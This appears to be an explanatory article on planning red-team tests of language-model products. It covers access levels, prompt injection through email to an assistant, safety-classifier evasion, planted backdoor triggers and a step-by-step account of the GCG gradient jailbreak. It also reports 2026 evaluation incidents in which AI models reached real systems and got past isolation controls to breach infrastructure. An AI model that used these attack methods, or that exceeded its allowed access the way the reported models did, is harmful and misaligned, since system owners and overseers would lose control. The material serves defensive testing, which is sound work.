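# Objectives, scope and access in red-teaming language models: which attacks black-box testing allows

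## What a red team tests, and what access means

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it, with its owner's permission, to find out how it fails. The red team may be people, programs or both. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define the practice as "a structured testing effort, often adopting adversarial methods", and include unforeseen behaviour among its targets. The structure comes from the objective and the scope. The objective is the claim about the system that the test should confirm or refute, for example that no customer can make a bank's assistant disclose another customer's balance. The scope is the set of components, interfaces and actions that the owner allows the team to touch. Whether the team can confirm or refute the claim depends a good deal on its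 access. Some teams can only type into the same box as the customers, while others can inspect the numbers inside the model or read the developer's files.

### The system as a chain

Most people use a language model as one component of a product, and an attack can succeed or fail at any component. An imaginary airline assistant, for example, answers questions and issues refunds. A customer types a message, the user input. The airline's software puts its own standing instructions, the system prompt, in front of that message. These might limit the assistant to bookings and to refunds of no more than 200 euros. The software also searches the airline's files for relevant passages and adds those (retrieval-augmented generation). The model receives all of this and produces text. A safety classifier, a separate model that blocks or flags forbidden material, may check the customer's message on the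 way in, the reply on the way out, or both. If the reply contains a command, the software runs a tool, in this case the payment system. The output is whatever reaches the customer at the end. In an agent, a system that works through a task in many steps, the tool's result goes back to the model as input and the cycle repeats.

The model receives the system prompt, the customer's message and the retrieved passages as one stream of text, with no separate channels for data and instructions. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems of such products to this. In an attack called prompt injection, an outsider plants an instruction in a document that the product retrieves, and the model can follow it as if the airline had written it.

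A tester who sees only a bad final result also learns little about which part of the system failed. If the assistant pays out 5,000 euros, the customer may have persuaded the model, or the payment tool may have no upper limit. A refusal is just as ambiguous, since it may come from the model or from a classifier behind it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that an auditor who only sends inputs and reads outputs cannot study the input and output filters separately from the rest of the system.

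Researchers have studied the parts of the chain unevenly. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 on the security of agents. About 66% (56 papers) dealt with what goes into the model, including prompt injection and jailbreaks (inputs by which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse). Only 4.7% (four papers) dealt with the layer where tools run and code executes. One reviewer classified most of the papers, so the exact shares are uncertain, but a large gap would remain even after many classification errors. A red team that takes its methods from the literature will find many for testing inputs but few for testing tools, which in the airline's case are what pay out money.

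Different organisations often own different parts of the system. The airline probably rents its model from a developer. If so, it can show a red team the system prompt and the payment tool's code, but it cannot give access to the model's internals because it doesn't have them.

### Black, grey and white boxes

The usual names for levels of access, such as "black-box", are older than language models. Software testers use them, and so do penetration testers, who attack a computer system with its owner's consent. The box is the system being tested, and its colour indicates how much of the inside the tester can access.

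"Open" can refer to what the tester examines or to what the tester knows, though. NIST's glossary entry *black box testing* gives a definition for each sense. The first describes testing what an application does "without peering into its internal structures or workings", and the second describes a method that "assumes no knowledge of the internal structure and implementation detail". NIST's matching entry for white-box testing, *comprehensive testing*, also focuses on knowledge, which must be "explicit and substantial". Penetration testers tend to make the distinction by knowledge too. In a white-box test the client briefs them on the system beforehand, and in a black-box test they may start with little more than the company's name.

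NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* separates two senses of access, the tester's position (outside the organisation's defences or already inside them) and the tester's prior knowledge. Under the guide, the level of access in an internal test depends on the test's goals and can extend to system administrator privileges.

With ordinary software, the two senses of access usually go together, because anyone who has the source code can both read how the program works and run it step by step. With language models, a person can easily have one without the other. Someone may have all of a model's weights without knowing what text it was trained on, or have a product's full design documents but be able to use it only through a chat window.

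### What comes back from one query

For language models, a cleaner way to sort the levels of access is by what the tester gets back from a single query.

A language model handles text in tokens, which are usually short words or pieces of longer ones. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. Suppose a tester asks the airline assistant for something it should refuse, in two different wordings, and the probabilities for the first token of each reply are as follows (the numbers are invented).

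| First token of the reply | Wording A: probability | Wording A: log-probability | Wording B: probability | Wording B: log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.85 | −0.16 |
| "I" | 0.08 | −2.53 | 0.09 | −2.41 |
| "Sure" | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.04 | −3.22 |
| all other tokens together | 0.01 | | 0.02 | |

A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of its probability. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the token. Engineers prefer it because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and logarithms turn that product into a sum.

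**Text only.** If the software always picks the most likely token, both wordings produce "Sorry" and the tester learns nothing about how their effects differ. If it samples tokens according to their probabilities, about 1% of replies to wording A and 4% of replies to wording B start with "Sure". The tester needs roughly 420 queries per wording for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5% false-positive rate.

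If the tester can see token probabilities as well as text, one query for each wording is enough to compare wordings A and B. The log-probability of "Sure" rises from −4.61 with A to −3.22 with B, so the tester knows that B has moved the model towards compliance even though every visible reply still begins with "Sorry".

**Access to any internal value, with its gradient,** takes three more terms to describe. The weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same from one query to the next. The activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes from a particular input, so they change with every query. The gradient of a score that the tester chooses, such as the log-probability of "Sure", is a list of how fast the score would change if each number in the input or the weights changed slightly. If raising one input number by 0.01 lifts the score by 0.06, and raising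 another by 0.01 lowers it by 0.02, the gradient for those two numbers is (6, −2). With probabilities, a tester can compare two wordings after trying both, but the gradient indicates which changes look promising before the tester has tried any, and gradient-based attacks build on that.

### Where the taxonomies disagree

Three widely useful classifications cut this range in different places, and the same word can stand for different things in each.

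*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study of how well defences hold up against determined attackers, uses three settings that match the three levels above almost exactly. In the "whitebox" setting, the attacker has the architecture and weights, observes internal states and can compute gradients of any internal or output value. In "blackbox (with logits)", each query returns scores for all possible tokens, either as probabilities or as logits, the raw scores from which the model computes probabilities. In "blackbox (generation only)", the attacker sees only the final text.

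Casper and colleagues would call the middle setting grey-box, a term they use for any limited view of the model's inner workings, including token probabilities and even some activations. Their term "de facto white-box" describes access that lets a tester run any process on the model indirectly. In their list of techniques, it permits everything that white-box access does except copying the weights. They use "outside-the-box" for access to the material around the model, meaning training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the results of the developer's own tests. This is separate from the range between black-box and white-box access, since a tester can have all the weights and none of this material.

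Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by knowledge, much as penetration testers do. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the training data, while a grey-box attacker has the model and its weights but not the training data. On a strict reading, nearly everyone who downloads a model whose developer has published the weights but kept the data is a grey-box attacker. The taxonomy is inconsistent on this point, since its pages on jailbreaks describe such models as offering "ready white-box access". It lists attackers' capabilities separately. Query access is the ability to send inputs, with or without log-probabilities and with more or less control over how the software picks tokens. Model control is the ability to change the weights, either directly or through a fine-tuning service, where a customer supplies examples and the developer trains the model further on them. Resource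 control is the ability to alter documents or web pages that the model will later receive. It requires no view of the model's internals. A tester with a text box and permission to edit one page in the airline's help centre can run tests that a tester with only the text box cannot.

| What the tester has | Nasr and colleagues | Casper and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues | Usage from here on |
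|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text replies | blackbox (generation only) | black-box | query access | black-box |
| Text and token probabilities | blackbox (with logits) | grey-box | query access with a richer reply | grey-box |
| Fine-tuning through a service, weights out of sight | no setting | a technique for de facto white-box and above | model control | grey-box |
| Any computation on the model, no copying | no separate setting | de facto white-box | no separate term | white-box |
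| Weights, activations and gradients | whitebox | white-box | grey-box or white-box, depending on knowledge of the training data | white-box |
| Documents, training data, code, staff | no setting | outside-the-box | part of the attacker's knowledge | outside-the-box |

From here on, black-box access means that the tester can send inputs and see outputs, and nothing else. Grey-box access adds some internal signal or control, such as token probabilities, a classifier's score or fine-tuning. White-box access means that the tester can read the weights and activations and compute gradients. Token probabilities count as grey-box access because they let a tester learn more from a single query, as the 420 repetitions above suggest. Nasr and colleagues use these terms differently from Casper and colleagues, and a "black-box" result in the Nasr paper may rest on signals that an ordinary user of a chat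 product never gets. Classifying fine-tuning as grey-box is the most debatable choice. Fine-tuning gives the tester powerful control, and Casper and colleagues have grounds for placing it at a higher level of access, but a customer who fine-tunes through a service still cannot see the weights or gradients.

### Access, information and time

Two teams with the same access to a model can still be in very different positions, depending on what they know about the system. A black-box team that knows a classifier checks every reply can design its inputs with that in mind, while a team that doesn't know may spend days working on the model's refusals when the classifier is what blocked it. Researchers disagree on how much a black-box attacker should be assumed to know. Vassilev and colleagues assume minimal knowledge, while Nasr and colleagues follow a convention from cryptography and assume the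 attacker knows the system's design, whatever the level of access.

Information also differs from access because an owner cannot take it back. NIST's 2008 guide notes that when an organisation wants both external and internal tests, the external one usually comes first. If the same testers did the internal test first, they would bring inside knowledge to a test meant to imitate an outsider, which would make the result less valid.

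Time, computing power and queries are limits separate from access. The same NIST guide notes that testers work under limits, especially of time, while malicious attackers can take as long as they need. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations of language models may therefore underestimate what people with "more time, resourcing, or luck" could find. Nasr and colleagues assume a large amount of computing power in all three of their settings, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much computing it takes to break. They do not count a defence as real protection if a few days of computing on ordinary hardware can break it. A team on a fixed contract does have limits, so it has to state its query budget, the number of inputs it may send to the target. Extra queries can make up for some missing access. In the example of the two wordings, a tester who sees only text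 needs about 840 queries to learn, with some risk of error, what a tester who sees token probabilities learns from two.

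## Stating the objective and finding the components it needs

An owner who asks a red team to "test the chatbot" has not said what would count as a finding or when the team may stop. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed the practice in industry and research. They wrote that the term's exact meaning remained unclear, and argued that offering red-teaming as a solution for every risk comes close to "security theater". They proposed a bank of questions for people planning a test. The planner's main job is to turn the owner's worry into a claim that test results could confirm or refute, and then to work out which parts of the system that claim involves.

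### A company assistant and three worries

Suppose a company gives its employees an assistant that runs on a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private. The company's software sends requests to the model through the developer's API, building each one from a system prompt, the employee's message and any mail and files it has retrieved. The assistant can read the employee's mailbox and every file the employee is allowed to open, and it can send mail from the employee's address. The company runs a safety classifier on what employees type, and the developer runs another on what the model writes.

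The company has three worries about it:

- Objective A: an email from an outsider can make the assistant send out a private file.
- Objective B: an employee can get forbidden content, such as working malicious code, past the safety classifiers.
- Objective C: the rented model carries a planted hidden trigger. Someone has tampered with its training so that a particular phrase switches on behaviour that the model otherwise never shows.

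Objective A is close to one that real red teams have worked on. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives an example from an actual exercise in which a company assistant reads and sends email, and attackers hide instructions in a message to make it send them private data.

### From a worry to a claim

As worded above, objective A doesn't specify who the outsider is, what the employee does in the meantime or which files count as private. A testable version would specify that the outsider has no account at the company, knows one employee's address and can send that employee up to 50 emails. The employee would only ask for a summary of the day's mail. The attack would succeed if the outsider caused a marked test file to arrive in an outside mailbox, which the tester can check.

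Objective B is harder to define precisely because someone has to judge the replies. A reply can be partly forbidden, or forbidden and useless. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of Microsoft's red team, reports that a language model works well as a judge on simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but is less reliable in specialised fields like medicine and cybersecurity, where the team brought in experts. A usable version of objective B therefore needs a list of forbidden requests, a person qualified to judge the replies, and a rule for what counts as a success.

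The rule also has to cover repetition, since an attack that fails once in a test may succeed later against real users. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024) advises teams to set the criteria for success and the number of repetitions in advance.

Teams sometimes start from a tool instead of an objective, and then they adopt the tool's assumptions. CSET reviewed 23 red-teaming resources and found that each tool's design has a threat model built in. For instance, a tool that uses prompt injection to make an assistant leak data by email won't fully represent the risk that the assistant damages the company's systems with no attacker involved. A company that ran only that tool might believe it had tested the assistant as a whole.

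### Five kinds of claim

Claims about failures differ in what it takes to confirm or refute them.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: a failure can happen | The assistant can mail a private file to an outside address | One case that the team can reproduce | A check of every route out; a clean run of tests may have missed the case |
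| Rate: it happens this often | Fewer than 1 in 100 summaries of ordinary mail set off an email that nobody asked for | Enough trials on a sample of ordinary mail | Too many failures in the same trials |
| Named attacker: this kind of person can cause it | An outsider with 50 emails can get the test file out | One success within the attacker's limits | Nothing conclusively; failure by a skilled team makes the claim less likely |
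| No attacker: nobody can cause it | No email, whoever writes it, can get a private file out | A design that rules the failure out; testing alone can't | One success by anyone, with any means |
| Component: it comes from this part | The file gets out because the mail tool accepts any recipient | The failure stops when the team changes only that part | The failure continues after the change |

A claim that a failure can occur is the easiest to confirm, because one bad transcript is enough. The transcript doesn't show how likely the prompt is to produce such a reply again, or why it did, and Bullwinkel and colleagues list both among the unknowns that remain after a finding. The failure need not involve an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested how a chatbot answered users in distress, who were not trying to break anything. They argue that harmful content is probably worse when an innocent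 user triggers it by accident than when a determined user extracts it.

To support a claim about a rate, the team needs a sample. If the assistant misfires on 1% of ordinary summaries, the chance of seeing no misfire in 300 independent trials is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So 300 trials without a misfire support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1% for mail like that in the sample. The claim doesn't extend to emails written to cause trouble, which are unlike those in the sample. By the same arithmetic, if each hostile email has an independent 1% chance of getting the file out, an attacker who sends 300 of them has about a 95% chance of at least one success.

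A named-attacker claim depends on limits such as the 50 emails, and a failed attempt partly reflects the testers' skill. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages (fake pages that steal passwords) past a detector they could only query. The winning team submitted last and needed 320 queries, while the third-place team submitted first and needed 608. Both relied on their own expertise in phishing. If the claim had been that an attacker could evade the detector with 400 queries, the winning team would have confirmed it and the third-place team would not.

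Testing can refute a claim that no attacker can cause a given outcome, but it cannot establish one. The Japan AI Safety Institute notes that even if every attack in an exercise fails, other attacks may succeed. Such a claim is very unlikely to hold for the text a language model writes. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work which found that, for any output a model has a non-zero probability of producing, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. The claim can still be true of a product. If the mail tool refuses every recipient outside the company, no email can make that tool deliver a file to an outsider, whatever the model writes. Files may still get out by other routes, which have to be traced.

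To test a claim that a particular component is responsible, the team changes that component and leaves the others alone. Often more than one is responsible. If the model obeys an instruction hidden in an email and the mail tool then sends the file to a stranger, fixing either the model or the mail tool stops the leak. The company can run this experiment on its own mail tool and classifier, but it can't switch off the developer's output classifier, so it may not be able to tell which component caused a refusal.

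In these terms, objective A is a named-attacker claim. Objective B can be a named-attacker claim about one employee, or a rate claim about a fixed list of forbidden requests. Objective C is an existence claim about one component, though the company would like to hear that there is no trigger. Queries are poorly suited to showing this because the tester doesn't know the trigger phrase.

### Imitating an attacker or finding failures

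A red team first chooses whether to imitate a realistic attacker or to find as many failures as it can. Imitating an attacker means using only the knowledge, tools and budget that such a person would plausibly have, while searching for failures means using everything the model's owner can provide. CSET compares the choice of equipment to testing a bank vault. A bank that fears burglars gives its testers lockpicks and rope, while one that fears a smooth talker gives them personnel files, and neither group of testers learns much about the other threat.

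Much of the case for imitation goes back to Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), who argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that researchers kept publishing sophisticated attacks on machine-learning systems while actual attackers used simple tricks. In their 2023 conference slides on the paper, they describe searching a public database of AI incidents and finding none that involved gradients. They then obtained data from a security company's working phishing detector, which in July 2022 had been uncertain about some 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the attackers had used techniques known for decades, including, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, cropping, masking and stretched logos.

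The reasoning behind this is that an attacker picks whichever method works for the least money and effort, and usually has to get past a whole system. Facebook's spam detection, another of the case studies, has several layers, and the first ones are meant to block attacks at scale, such as those that need many queries. Researchers had mostly ignored the money and effort that attacks take. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

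Similarly, Bullwinkel and colleagues report that in Microsoft's experience with generative AI, basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. Gradient methods need a lot of computation and usually full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give. Hand-written jailbreaks also circulate on forums far more widely than machine-optimised ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with simple techniques and with attacks on the whole system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also argues that a real attacker has no access to the gradients of deployed software that detects network intrusions.

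The evidence for imitation is weaker than the slogan suggests, though. The phishing pages came from those the detector was uncertain about, so a page that had fooled it completely would not have been included. Incident databases contain only what people noticed and reported. The Apruzzese slides end their discussion of the question with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The point about gradients also applies less well to language models than to intrusion detectors, because anyone can download the weights of some language models.

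A more basic objection is that a defence also has to hold against next year's attackers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. Some of these defences worked by making the gradient useless to the standard attacks. The vulnerable inputs still existed, and attacks designed with the defence in mind found them. Seven of the nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year failed. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the system's design for the same reason. A test that imitates today's attacker also goes out of date as attacks become cheaper. According to a commentary in SC Media, researchers at the 2026 Black Hat security conference put the cost of red-teaming with AI agents at a fraction of what it had been.

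The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because an attacker can know a system's design without having its gradients. An attacker who has learned that the company's classifier reads only what employees type can exploit that with an ordinary email. Which position to follow usually depends on the kind of claim being tested. For a named-attacker claim, the team should imitate that attacker, since a success that took more than the attacker has wouldn't confirm the claim. For a no-attacker claim, which the company might test because it plans to advertise its defence, the team should use every advantage available. For objective A, it makes sense to start by imitating the attacker, since an outsider can send emails for almost nothing. If simple emails get through, the company has its answer and can leave attacks that need more resources for later.

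### Tracing back from the harm

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the impact, the damage at the end, and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. In their experience this is more likely to produce findings that matter in the real world than starting from a list of attacks. The Japanese guide adds a map of how information flows between the model and the other components. Together they give a procedure:

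1. Describe the harm as an event at the edge of the system, such as a private file arriving in a stranger's mailbox.
2. List every component that could carry out the last step.
3. For each one, ask what it takes as input and which component supplies it, and repeat the question there.
4. Stop at each point where a potential attacker can put data in.
5. Put every component on the resulting paths in scope, and note who owns it.

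For objective A, the obvious last step is the mail tool, but it could also be the reply on the employee's screen. In an example from Bullwinkel and colleagues, a scammer's email makes an assistant that summarises mail display a malicious link, and the damage occurs when the user clicks it. A company that guards only the mail tool would miss this route. In the step before, the model produces the output that supplies both the mail tool and the screen. The model's input consists of the system prompt, the employee's request, and the retrieved mail and files. Anyone who knows the employee's address can add text to the mail, and suppliers and customers can add text to the files if the company lets them share documents.

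Different types of entry point need separate tests. Microsoft's team found a model that usually refused forbidden requests typed as text but often complied when the same requests appeared as words inside an image. If the assistant reads pictures attached to emails, the red team has to test the pictures as well as the text.

The trace also includes components that have nothing to do with language models. In a video-processing product, Microsoft's team found that outdated video software could let an attacker reach internal resources. In another operation, the team chained several weaknesses, so testing any one component would have shown only part of the attack. The team used one prompt injection to learn the names of internal functions and a second to make the system write a script that called them, then ran the script to extract private data.

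*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) gives a general reason for including the whole path. Later stages of these systems tend to accept what earlier stages pass them without checking it again, so one corrupted step can spread. This single-author preprint tested commercial models through text alone and inferred what happened between the stages from the models' replies. It is better evidence for the value of tracing the path than for how often real products fail this way.

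The team can drop some attack paths. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that small models may be unable to read text in an encoding such as base64, which turns data into strings of letters and digits, so testing them with encoded instructions would waste effort. The team should confirm this with a few harmless encoded messages before dropping the path, and check again whenever the developer replaces the model.

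For objective B, the trace starts from forbidden text on the employee's screen and runs back through the developer's output classifier, the model and the company's input classifier to the employee's message. The company may have overlooked another branch. Employees can put text into files that the assistant reads, but the input classifier checks only what employees type.

For objective C, tracing the components leads outside the company almost immediately. A trigger would be in the weights, which come from the developer's training process. Someone could have inserted data through the web pages and datasets that the developer collected, or through the developer's staff and suppliers.

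| Component | Owner | Objective A | Objective B | Objective C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming mail and its filter | Company | Main entry point | Possible entry point | Could deliver the trigger phrase |
| Files and their permissions | Company | What the attacker wants, and a second entry point | Possible entry point | Could deliver the trigger phrase |
| System prompt and retrieval software | Company | On the path | On the path | Carries the phrase to the model |
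| Input classifier | Company | Off the path, since it reads only typed messages | On the path | Might block a typed phrase |
| Model weights | Developer | On the path | On the path | Where the trigger would sit |
| Output classifier | Developer | On the path | Last check before the screen | Might hide a triggered reply |
| Mail tool | Company | Way out | Off the path | Way out, if the trigger causes leaks |
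| Training data and training records | Developer and its suppliers | Off the path | Off the path | Origin of the trigger |

### What the company cannot grant

The company owns nearly everything that objective A depends on, apart from the model and its output classifier. It owns almost nothing that objective C depends on and, like the airline, has no model weights that it could let a red team inspect. The Japanese guide concludes that "basically" only black-box testing is possible for a commercial model. It also warns that the developer may provide few logs, not disclose its protective measures, and treat its training data as confidential. The guide suggests establishing which kind of testing each component allows before drawing up the overall plan.

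The developer's terms of use limit even black-box testing. They may cap the number of queries, and the guide tells teams to avoid anything that could slow the service for other customers. For objective B, hundreds of requests for malicious code from one account look like abuse, and the developer cannot tell from the requests alone that they come from a test. The company should get the developer's written agreement before sending any of them.

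The law narrows the scope too. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's communications regulator, notes that making or possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in the UK, so a firm can't directly test whether its model will produce any. Objective B's list of forbidden requests has to exclude requests for this material. The Japanese guide recommends that teams record the high-risk scenarios they decided not to run, so that readers of the results don't assume the model is safe in those scenarios.

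When an objective depends on components the company can't open, the company can ask the developer for evidence or replace the objective with one about its own components. For example, it probably can't show that the rented model has no trigger, but it can test whether the mail tool blocks messages to outside recipients whatever the model writes. Such a block would limit the damage a trigger could do.

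### The test environment belongs to the scope

The plan should cover the environment where attacks run as carefully as it covers the target. According to the Japanese guide, a test in the production environment, the live system that people use, can degrade the service or set off alarms. Testing in a staging environment, a copy kept for testing, avoids this, but the results may differ from those on the live system.

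Events in 2026 showed that the copy can be dangerous too. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player hunts for hidden text in a deliberately vulnerable system. A third party supplied the environments, and Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing its records. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports three incidents across six of the 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet, or about one run in 23,500. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between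 Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the environment online.

OpenAI's best-known case was different because the models were isolated and got around it. OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the breach on 21 July. A later account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), states that models running with reduced safeguards in internal cybersecurity evaluations got past the controls separating them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June to agents moving through its network. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

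The SC Media commentary describes another OpenAI case, also in an Irregular environment that was supposed to be offline. A fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, and the model attacked the real site. Irregular has since traced its customers' disclosures to one fault in a single evaluation scenario. The commentary rightly distinguishes this case from the Hugging Face breach, because a check of the settings could have caught the misconfigured environment, while the breach involved a previously unknown vulnerability.

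The June alert shows why a plan needs stop rules before testing starts. The Japanese guide calls for the parties to agree in advance on criteria for stopping and continuing, and on whom to contact. A rule such as "any connection to an address outside the list ends the run" leaves less to the judgement of whoever is on duty at night.

The commentary also proposes three contract terms for companies that buy tests. Testers would keep a dated record of each run, listing the environment version, network rules, targets, model and safeguards. They would have to notify a customer of any serious fault in an environment its runs had used, even if someone else's test revealed the fault. The customer could also ask them to check its past runs against a faulty configuration. These are one commentator's suggestions, and none of them would have kept a model off the internet. They would help establish afterwards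 who was affected. Two of the organisations in the Anthropic cases had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them.

For the company assistant, a safe copy needs invented employees, marked test files and an "outside" mailbox on a domain the company owns, so that no invented address can belong to a stranger. The mail server should refuse every other destination, and the team should confirm this before the first attack by trying to send mail to one. This block has to be outside the assistant, because the team is testing the assistant's behaviour. The copy is still not isolated, because each request goes to the developer's servers, where the rented model runs. If an attack on objective A works in the copy, the team can repeat it a few times on the live system, with the same marked file and mailbox, to find out whether the live mail filter stops it.

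## Attacks that need the model's weights

A team with a copy of a model's weights can calculate gradients and use them to search for attack text. It can also alter the activations while the model runs, or change the weights by training the model further. The company with the email assistant can do none of this to its rented model, but it can do all of it to its own input classifier if it runs the classifier on its own machines.

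### Why a gradient needs the weights

To calculate a gradient, software first runs the model forwards on some text and computes the score that the attacker has chosen. It then works backwards through the model's layers, multiplying at each one by numbers that depend on the weights and on the activations the text produced, until it has the gradient for every input number. This backward pass takes about as much computing as a few forward passes, however many numbers the input has. A tester who receives only replies has neither the weights nor the activations, so they cannot run the backward pass.

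### Greedy coordinate gradient

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known attack that needs the model's weights. GCG adds a 20-token suffix, usually gibberish, to a forbidden request and keeps changing the suffix until the model complies.

The attacker first picks the opening of a compliant reply, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The search then tries to lower the loss, which is the negative log-probability of that opening. In the earlier example, wording A gave "Sure" a probability of 0.01. Suppose the model would then give "here" 0.6 and "is" 0.9. The probability of all three tokens is 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.0054, so the loss is −ln 0.0054, or about 5.2. "Sure" alone accounts for 4.6 of that. Zou and colleagues found that a model that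 had begun to comply tended to continue. They made the opening repeat the request because a suffix can also make "Sure" likely by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke.

The next step is to choose which token to swap and what to replace it with. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 2,000,000 possible swaps, and testing them individually would take a query for each one, just to make a single change. GCG avoids this by representing each token as a list of 100,000 entries, with a one for the token in use and zeros everywhere else. One backward pass gives the gradient for every entry in all 20 lists, which provides an estimate of the effect of every possible swap.

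The estimates can be wrong, because a gradient describes small changes and replacing a whole token is a large one. For example, the gradient might predict that one token will lower the loss by 0.9 and another by 0.7, but running the model might show that the first raises it by 0.1 and the second lowers it by 0.3. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist tokens, then tests a sample of them by running the model.

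| Step | Calculation in one round | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Probability of the chosen opening with the current suffix | Token probabilities |
| Ranking | Estimated effect of all 2,000,000 swaps, from one backward pass | Weights and activations |
| Shortlist | The 256 most promising tokens at each of the 20 positions, 5,120 in all | The ranking |
| Evaluation | Exact loss for 512 swaps drawn at random from the shortlist | Token probabilities |
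| Swap | The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix | The 512 losses |

Zou and colleagues ran 500 rounds of 512 evaluations each, so one suffix took 256,000 evaluations. Testing every possible swap in every round would have taken a billion.

When the attacker sees only the model's text output, the ranking step fails because it needs a gradient, and the evaluation step fails as well. The attacker can still send 512 candidate wordings, but all 512 replies may begin with "Sorry". Telling those candidates apart by repeated sampling would take about 420 queries per wording, as worked out earlier. One round would then take about 215,000 queries, and the whole search more than 100 million. If the model's owner supplies token probabilities, the evaluation step works again and only the ranking step is missing.

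GCG worked well on the small open models of 2023. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 harmful instructions and tried it on 100 others, where it succeeded on 98 with Vicuna-7B and 84 with Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt, an older method, succeeded on 98 and 35 respectively. It also uses the gradient and ran the same number of evaluations, but in each round it picks one position in advance, while GCG considers all 20. Much of GCG's advantage on Llama-2 therefore came from spreading its evaluations across positions. Some of the suffixes also worked on closed models, so black-box testers can use them as transfer attacks.

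### Images and text

Casper and colleagues write that white-box attacks are more efficient, and that withstanding them gives greater assurance that a model is robust. A team with the weights can also send queries, so the extra access can't make it weaker. Whether its gradient methods beat the alternatives differs between images and text.

Gradients clearly help an attacker who targets an image model. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, and the attacker can change every one of them by an amount too small to see. The gradient is accurate over such small changes, and the attacker can recalculate it after each step. Nasr and colleagues recall that simple algorithms of this sort, which need little compute, broke defences against adversarial examples far more effectively than any human could.

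An attacker with a 20-token suffix has only 20 tokens to change and can't change any of them slightly. Zou and colleagues blamed this for the failure of earlier automatic attacks on text. *TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies a related flaw in how GCG ranks candidate token swaps. GCG multiplies the distance a swap moves the input by how well the move lines up with the direction that lowers the loss fastest. A swap that moves the input 10 units at 60 degrees to that direction scores 10 × 0.5 = 5, while one that moves it 4 units exactly in that direction scores 4 × 1 = 4. The first swap ranks higher, although GCG's estimate is probably less reliable at that distance. TAO-Attack instead gives priority to direction.

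The tokens found by the search can also change when the attack is sent, because the product receives a string of characters and sometimes splits it into different tokens. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) had to discard every swap whose text did not split back into the same tokens.

### How gradient attacks on text perform now

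Nasr and colleagues, who broke twelve defences, called current gradient methods for text "still unreliable" and recommended attacks that work on the wording directly. Hofer and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly, using 80 pairs of tasks in a simulated workplace, bank, travel service and chat system. In each pair, an agent received an ordinary request from a user and a planted instruction to do something else, and software checked whether it had carried out the planted action. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the gradient method GCG succeeded in 24.1% of attempts. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a black-box method in which one language model writes and revises the injections, succeeded in 45.2%.

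Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap to GCG's instability under a reasonable computing budget. Some of the gap may also come from TAP's use of GPT-5, a far stronger model than the target, to write its injections. Hofer and colleagues found that TAP did worse with weaker writers. GCG had no such help, and it optimised for a sentence in which the agent promised to act rather than for the action itself. The result shows that having the weights isn't reason enough to start with GCG, but it doesn't show that gradients are useless.

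Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tabulate 34 jailbreak methods in their survey *SoK*, of which only six require full white-box access. They judge attacks that rewrite whole prompts to be more efficient than those that search token by token, because they need fewer queries and less computing per candidate.

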